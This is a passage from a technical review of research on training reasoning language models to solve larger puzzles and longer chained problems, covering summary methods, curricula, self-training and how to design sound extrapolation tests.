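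Small puzzles need little text, so a model trained on them may learn a sound search but also learn to stop after a few thousand tokens. This could affect its results on larger puzzles. Something similar could explain the shrinking traces in the Apple experiments, but those experiments did not test it.

Wu, Qu and colleagues propose a method, also called Reasoning Cache, that keeps each stretch of text short. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of at most about 2,000, and starts again with only the problem and the summary. It repeats this a dozen times or more. The researchers trained the model to do this by giving it problems together with earlier summaries and rewarding correct answers at each stage.

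The table gives results on a mathematics competition from November 2025, which took place after the release of the base model.

| Model | Summaries | Token budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | 16,000 | 39.8% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | No | 32,000 | 48.3% |
| Base model | Yes | 192,000 | 56.7% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | 192,000 | 60.2% |
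| After training with summaries | Yes | 192,000 | 66.3% |

Summaries added 17 percentage points without any training, so a single trace understated what the base model could do. Training with summaries added almost ten more. With about 500,000 tokens, the trained model came close to 70%.

The researchers also collected problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 independent attempts. With 256,000 tokens and summaries, the base model solved 20% of them within 16 attempts and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Continuing from earlier work can therefore succeed where starting over hundreds of times does not. All of these problems came from mathematics, and other tests used science questions, so the experiments do not measure how much larger a puzzle the method lets a model solve.

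### Learning to write better summaries

Cao and Xie tried the approach on puzzles in November 2026. They left the solver unchanged and trained only a second model, which writes the summaries. To compute its reward, they record how the solver continues from its full text, then measure the probability the solver assigns to the same continuation given only the summary. The reward favors summaries that change the solver's predictions as little as possible, and does not depend on correct answers. The solver works in stretches of about 4,000 tokens, and the last 128 tokens always stay in place.

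On the prompt with 64 multiplications, the solver got 47% right when it worked in one long text. Splitting the work into stretches and copying the end of the previous text into each new one raised this to 74%, and using trained summaries instead raised it to 82%. A perfect record of which problems were finished would have given 87.5%.

Reasoning Cache did much worse on this task, even with a list of all previous answers in place of a summary. After eight attempts it had answered 28% of problems 57 to 63 correctly, compared with 80% for the trained summaries. Each attempt could run to 16,000 tokens, and the solver usually broke down before reaching the end of the problem list. Summaries help only if the stretches of reasoning between them are short enough for the model to work reliably.

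The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym. In a Zebra puzzle, the player uses clues to work out who lives in which house and each person's characteristics. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In Futoshiki, the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy inequality signs. The table gives accuracy with 32,000 tokens.

| Puzzle | No summaries | Untrained summaries | Reasoning Cache | Trained summaries |
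|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 48.1% | 51.5% | 53.8% | 54.6% |
| Sokoban | 37.5% | 34.0% | 39.9% | 41.6% |
| Futoshiki | 45.2% | 34.2% | 42.4% | 46.1% |

Without summaries, the solver often wrote that it was giving up and then repeated itself until its tokens ran out. Poor summaries could be worse than none because they left out facts such as the goal positions in Sokoban. With Reasoning Cache on Futoshiki, a false conclusion that the puzzle had no solution could pass from one summary to the next.

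Only the Zebra test included puzzles larger than those in training. The summary writer trained on puzzles with up to seven people and six characteristics, and half of the test puzzles had seven of each. One more characteristic multiplies the possible arrangements by 5,040, although the extrapolation ratio is only 1.17. With 128,000 tokens, the solver scored 17 points higher with trained summaries than without summaries, or 11 points higher if runs that used up their tokens had to answer anyway. Reasoning Cache scored another 2.6 points higher.

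Cao and Xie report one score for both sizes, which leaves the gain on the larger puzzles alone unknown. The solver also never trained on any of these puzzles, so the experiment tests whether the summary writer extrapolates. The experiment does show that some of the solver's failures came from working in a long text, because the solver found more solutions with the same parameters when its text stayed short.

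### Why released models don't give a clean test

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine families of puzzles with adjustable size. These two models have larger context windows, of about 1 million and 400,000 tokens, which limit the prompt and answer together. At ten tokens per move, they can fit Tower of Hanoi solutions for at most 16 and 15 disks, respectively. The paper attributes sharp collapse on this puzzle to local errors that compound once a solution is too long for the model to keep track of the position. Stronger models have since replaced both models, so these tests do not establish where the best models of late 2026 fail.

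Even a precise failure point would be weak evidence about extrapolation, because the companies do not disclose which puzzle sizes their models trained on. A model that fails at nine disks may have trained on puzzles with up to four and extrapolated well beyond them, or it may have trained on nine and never mastered them. Similarly, a model that solves ten disks may have learned a general procedure on smaller puzzles, or it may have trained on ten.

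The same problem affects the conclusions of both critical studies. The Apple researchers suggest that models did badly on River Crossing because large examples are rare on the web, but acknowledge that they do not know the training data. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning models remain tied to the kinds of problems they trained on, but list the missing details of that training among their limitations. Their results show where accuracy falls, but the link to the training range is a guess. The ScaleLogic tests of released models have the same weakness.

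Using newly generated puzzles and random labels rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have practised on other puzzles of the same size, which is what matters for the extrapolation ratio. Outsiders also cannot train a second copy of the model on a different range of sizes to see whether the collapse then happens at a different size. The companies could run this test, or publish the size settings of the generators they used in training.

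## Training choices that extend the reach

Researchers who control the training can choose which puzzle sizes a model trains on. When the goal is to solve very large puzzles, training on them directly often fails, because the model almost never solves one and reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success.

### Why very large instances give no signal

By the constant-slip formula, a model that gets each of m blocks right with probability p solves the whole puzzle with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.5 and m = 20, that is about one in a million. GRPO can learn from a puzzle only if the attempts at it include both successes and failures, and the last column of the table shows how often this happens in eight attempts.

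| Blocks | Correct answers at p = 0.5 | Puzzles with both right and wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 66% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |

With 20 blocks, the model learns from only about one puzzle in 131,000. But if it practiced on short puzzles first and this raised p to 0.9, it would solve 12% of the 20-block puzzles.

Puzzles can also be too easy to learn from. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems. The share that it solved in every attempt rose from almost zero to more than 50% within 50 training steps and settled at about 75%, which left roughly 3,000 problems to learn from. A curriculum that starts with small puzzles and moves up to larger ones avoids both puzzles that are too easy and puzzles that are too hard. In ScaleLogic, such a curriculum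 also slowed the growth in required training as proof depth increased.

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a curriculum can reduce the number of attempts needed in training. In its simplified model, the strength of the training signal relative to its noise is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance of success. The attempts needed to train only on full-length problems therefore grow exponentially with length. A curriculum adds one step at a time and moves on once the model has mastered it. To solve 20-step problems half the time, the model must get each step right about 96.6% of the time (0.5^(1/20)). With the curriculum, the attempts needed per update grow only in proportion to length. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps while it practises later ones.

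### Building long solutions from short ones

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can reach a long target length even if the base model is competent only at a much shorter one. The task is to predict the final state of a simple machine after T steps. At each step, the machine reads a symbol and moves to a new state by a fixed rule that the learner does not know. For example, the state could be the last digit of a running total. Starting from 7, adding 5 changes the state to 2, and then adding 9 changes it to 1.

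The proof assumes that the current state contains everything needed to continue, so any stretch of a long problem is a valid short problem. It also assumes that the rule is deterministic and the same at every step, and that the base model solves any block of B steps with at least some fixed probability. A checker must be able to confirm a proposed state after any number of steps, not just at the end.

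The algorithm, AutoLearn.RL, first cuts each long problem into blocks and finds the correct state at the end of each block. It samples answers to the first block until the checker accepts one, then starts the second block from that state, and so on. If each attempt at a block succeeds with probability p = 0.5, a problem with 20 blocks takes about 40 block-length attempts on average, as much text as two attempts at the whole problem. Sampling whole solutions until one got all 20 blocks right would take about a million attempts.

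The algorithm then trains on the blocks, using ordinary reinforcement learning or a similar method. A model that solved 75% of blocks would solve only 0.3% of 20-block problems. The algorithm therefore uses boosting, which trains several models in turn, each concentrating on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and takes their most common answer. An error rate of at most 1/80 per block guarantees that the combined model solves at least three quarters of the 20-block problems. The number of models required grows only logarithmically with the number of blocks. The combined model works through a long problem one block at a time, starting each block from the final state of the previous one. A further round of boosting on whole problems brings the error rate down to any chosen level ε.

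Let 1/a be the lowest chance that the base model gives the right final state for a block, and 1/q the lowest chance that it gets every step of the block right. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the algorithm calls the checker at most about

d/ε + (T/B) × d × a + d × q

times, where d measures how varied the candidate rules are. The first term is the cost of reaching the required accuracy, the second of finding the states between blocks, and the third of training on blocks. The number of blocks, T/B, appears only as a factor. If the algorithm trained on whole problems instead, q would have to describe the full length and could be as large as q^(T/B). With q = 2 and 20 blocks, that is about a million instead of 2.

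The checker is a demanding assumption because, although a program can easily confirm a running total, in Countdown it would have to solve the rest of the puzzle to determine whether the first operation was a good one. The theorem also covers only models that use the current state alone, whereas a transformer can use all the earlier text. Rajaraman and colleagues list this restriction among the simplifications they would like to remove.

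The algorithm also trains on problems of the full length T, so T is within the training range. The theorem shows how to reach a chosen size efficiently, but gives no guarantee for larger sizes.

### Problems just beyond current ability

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) examined which problem sizes a model learns most from. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch, so they knew every problem size each model had seen.

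The problems were arithmetic stories in which, for example, the number of lions in one zoo might depend on the number of elephants in another. The generator first built a graph of these dependencies and then turned it into text. A problem's depth was its number of arithmetic operations. A program accepted a solution only if every required step and the final answer were correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

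Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model could solve nearly all of these, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of this model with reinforcement learning, each on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of operation counts.

| Operations in reinforcement learning | Position relative to the base model's ability | Reward during training |
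|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Within it | Levelled off |
| 9–12 | Partly beyond it | Rose substantially |
| 11–14 | Just beyond it | Rose substantially |
| 17–20 | Far beyond it | Levelled off |

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues found for released models. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points in that range, and also raised it on problems with 15 to 20 operations. These larger problems test size extrapolation because they have 1.07 to 1.43 times as many operations as the largest training problems.

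Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also produced the largest increase in the probability that the model assigned to correct solutions with 15 to 20 operations. Training on 17 to 20 helped less, although that range included most of the tested depths. This model benefited more from training on problems it could sometimes solve than on problems of the target size. Similarly, in the shortest-path experiment, slightly longer paths helped and much longer ones hurt.

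The content of pretraining also mattered. Zhang and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of the hardest problems in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when these made up 20% of pretraining, adding more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The reward hardly improved when pretraining included almost none of the hardest problems. Raising their share above 20% made the final model better still, but reinforcement learning accounted for less of its success.

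In another experiment, the only school stories in pretraining were problems with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used school stories of every depth up to 20. If at least 1% of the pretraining examples were about schools, the model learned to solve the deeper problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. With 0.1% or none, it failed to learn. The model needed pretraining on the elementary steps in the new setting, but not on long examples. Because reinforcement learning covered all the depths, the experiment tested transfer to a new setting rather than to larger problems.

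Zhang and colleagues also found that, with the same total computation, supervised training on solutions followed by reinforcement learning did up to 10.8 points better than reinforcement learning alone on problems with 15 to 20 operations. But at larger computation budgets, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on these problems. Including the correctness of each step in the reward added 4 to 5 points to pass@1. Changing the training problems can also help, as training on functions with a single solution did in function inversion.

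### Chaining problems that a model can solve

Ordinary mathematics problems don't come in adjustable sizes, but researchers can build longer ones by linking problems so that each depends on the answer to the previous one. Motwani and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In one chain, the first answer is the $10 a babysitter earns, which sets the price of a wallet at $100 in the second problem. The second answer is the $5 a girl still needs to buy the wallet, which sets the length of a letter at five pages in the third. The model then has to work out how many pages the letter writer sends in a year.

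They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, rewarding only the last answer. The curriculum was 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. Three other versions used the same amount of computation. The table gives accuracy in per cent by the number of problems in the chain.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
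| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Single problems | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Even mix of one to five | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Before training, the model solved 83% of single problems. If chaining added no difficulty, the model would have solved 69% of chains of two, but it solved only 35%. Practising single problems hardly changed this. The curriculum raised accuracy on chains of two to 58.5%, so the model mostly learned to use one answer in the next problem, as Kong and colleagues found with string functions.

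Each stage also prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to four, the model solved 9.2% of chains of five, compared with 3.6% originally. If all chains of five were equally hard, eight attempts at each would produce at least one success on about 54% of them, up from about 25%, so GRPO would provide a useful training signal about twice as often.

The comparison with the even mix probably overstates the curriculum's advantage. Accuracy on chains of three fell from 20% to 2% with the mix, even though it included plenty of short chains that the model could already solve. Something other than a lack of reward must have gone wrong in that run. In ScaleLogic, an even mix worked well, though more slowly than a curriculum.

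Chains of six to eight problems were longer than any used in the reinforcement learning. The curriculum model solved only 2% to 4% of them in one attempt, too few to determine how its accuracy declines. But even with 128 attempts per chain, it still solved clearly more than the original model, whereas a model trained on single problems did not. This suggests that the curriculum helped the model find solutions that had been extremely rare before.

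Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to harder mathematics problems. Suppose the answer to one problem is 7 and another problem contains the number 1. To combine them, the researchers call the first answer X, replace the 1 in the second problem with Y, and add the condition that Y is 6 less than X. The combined problem has the same final answer as the second problem, so its answer is already known. They used a language model to write and check the combinations, and turned 12,000 problems into about 199,000 two-part ones.

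They then tested models on three-part problems, an extrapolation ratio of 1.5.

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

If every part is equally hard, the smallest model's success rate per part rose from 74% to 89%. Some of this gain may come from the wording, because the models trained on ordinary problems, unlike the others, had not practised problems that define X and Y this way. Testing both groups on two-part problems as well would show how much of the advantage exists without any increase in problem size.

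Further comparisons suggest that linking the problems matters. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% on six ordinary science and mathematics benchmarks after training on the original problems, and 30.3% after training on the same number of two-part problems. It averaged 24.8% when the two parts were placed one after the other without a link, and 28.0% when the prompt supplied the first answer. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong value for X, so rewarding the final answer also rewarded getting the first part right, without a separate check.

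Training only on three-part problems gave 29.8%, slightly less than training on two-part problems. Training on ordinary, two-part and three-part problems in succession gave 36.4%, although the added stages also meant more training.

### Training on a model's own answers

All these methods rely on a known answer or a checker. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) have a model produce its own training examples. It answers problems slightly harder than those it has trained on, trains on its answers, and moves on to harder ones. Transformers that began with 10-digit addition reached 100 digits this way, with no apparent sign of levelling off. The method also worked on string manipulation and mazes.

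This requires the model to extrapolate a little in every round, since otherwise it would train on mistakes. In some cases, keeping only correct answers improved performance on harder problems exponentially from round to round. With this filter, the method resembles imitating correct answers, which Yuan and colleagues found much weaker than reinforcement learning on string functions. An important difference is that Lee and colleagues kept raising the difficulty, while Yuan and colleagues trained only on pairs of functions. Starting from pretrained models also sped up training on several tasks.

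### When the training range moves with the model

If each round of training adds one digit, a model that goes from 10-digit to 100-digit sums extrapolates by a ratio of 1.1 in the first round and 1.01 in the last, when it has already trained on 99-digit sums. The overall ratio of 10 therefore overstates how far the model extrapolates. The result is still valuable because it shows that a model can extend its range without anyone supplying longer solutions.

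Solving larger puzzles after training on progressively larger ones is weaker evidence of a general procedure than solving sizes the model never trained on, because a model could pass every round with a series of heuristics that each work only at certain sizes. For example, a Countdown model that knows the 96 shapes of four-number solutions might find a few five-number solutions by luck, learn their shapes from the reward, and gradually add more to its list. It would then solve five-number puzzles but fail at six-number ones until it had trained on those too.

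One way to detect this is to measure, at every stage, how much accuracy the model keeps on the next size before it is trained on that size. Motwani and colleagues' results allow this comparison.

| Longest chain in training | Accuracy at that length | Accuracy with one more problem | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 39.4% | 47% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 28.6% | 51% |
| 3 | 37.8% | 15.6% | 41% |
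| 4 | 18.2% | 9.2% | 51% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 3.5% | 36% |

When a chain grew by one problem, the model kept about half of its accuracy or less, however long the chains in training were. If it had learned to carry answers forward reliably, that share would have approached 85%, since the model gets only 14% to 17% of single problems wrong. The curriculum improved accuracy at nearly every length, but the model did not get better at handling one additional problem.

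To keep a test of size extrapolation meaningful, the experimenter has to set a maximum training size in advance and reserve everything larger for the test. Systems that raise the difficulty automatically, such as *RLVE*, need to stop at that limit. Problems without answers also count toward the training range, so a model that trains on its own answers to 50-digit sums has 50 digits in its range. Long problems that an algorithm cuts into blocks count too, because the blocks may start from states that occur only in long computations.

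The limit should also cover earlier training. Zhang and colleagues count a test as extrapolation only if its problems are deeper than those in every training phase, including pretraining. By that standard, after training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, their gains on 15 to 20 operations qualify, but their larger gains on 11 to 14 do not. The experiments with chained mathematics problems cannot meet this standard because they started from Qwen models whose full training data is not public. Their longer chains were new only relative to the reinforcement learning data.

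The reserved sizes must also play no part in training decisions. If an experimenter saves 20 versions of a model and picks the one that does best on eight-number Countdown, that size is no longer an independent test. The experimenter can use medium-sized puzzles to choose instead, as long as those sizes no longer count as reserved. For chained problems, the individual links should also be new, so that a model cannot rely on memorized answers.

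The sizes reserved for testing should extend well beyond the training limit, since a curriculum already depends on some success at the next size up. Comparing copies of the model trained on different ranges also helps. If copies trained on puzzles of up to 10, 20 and 40 steps all reach the same size, the copy trained on only 10 steps provides the best evidence of a general procedure.
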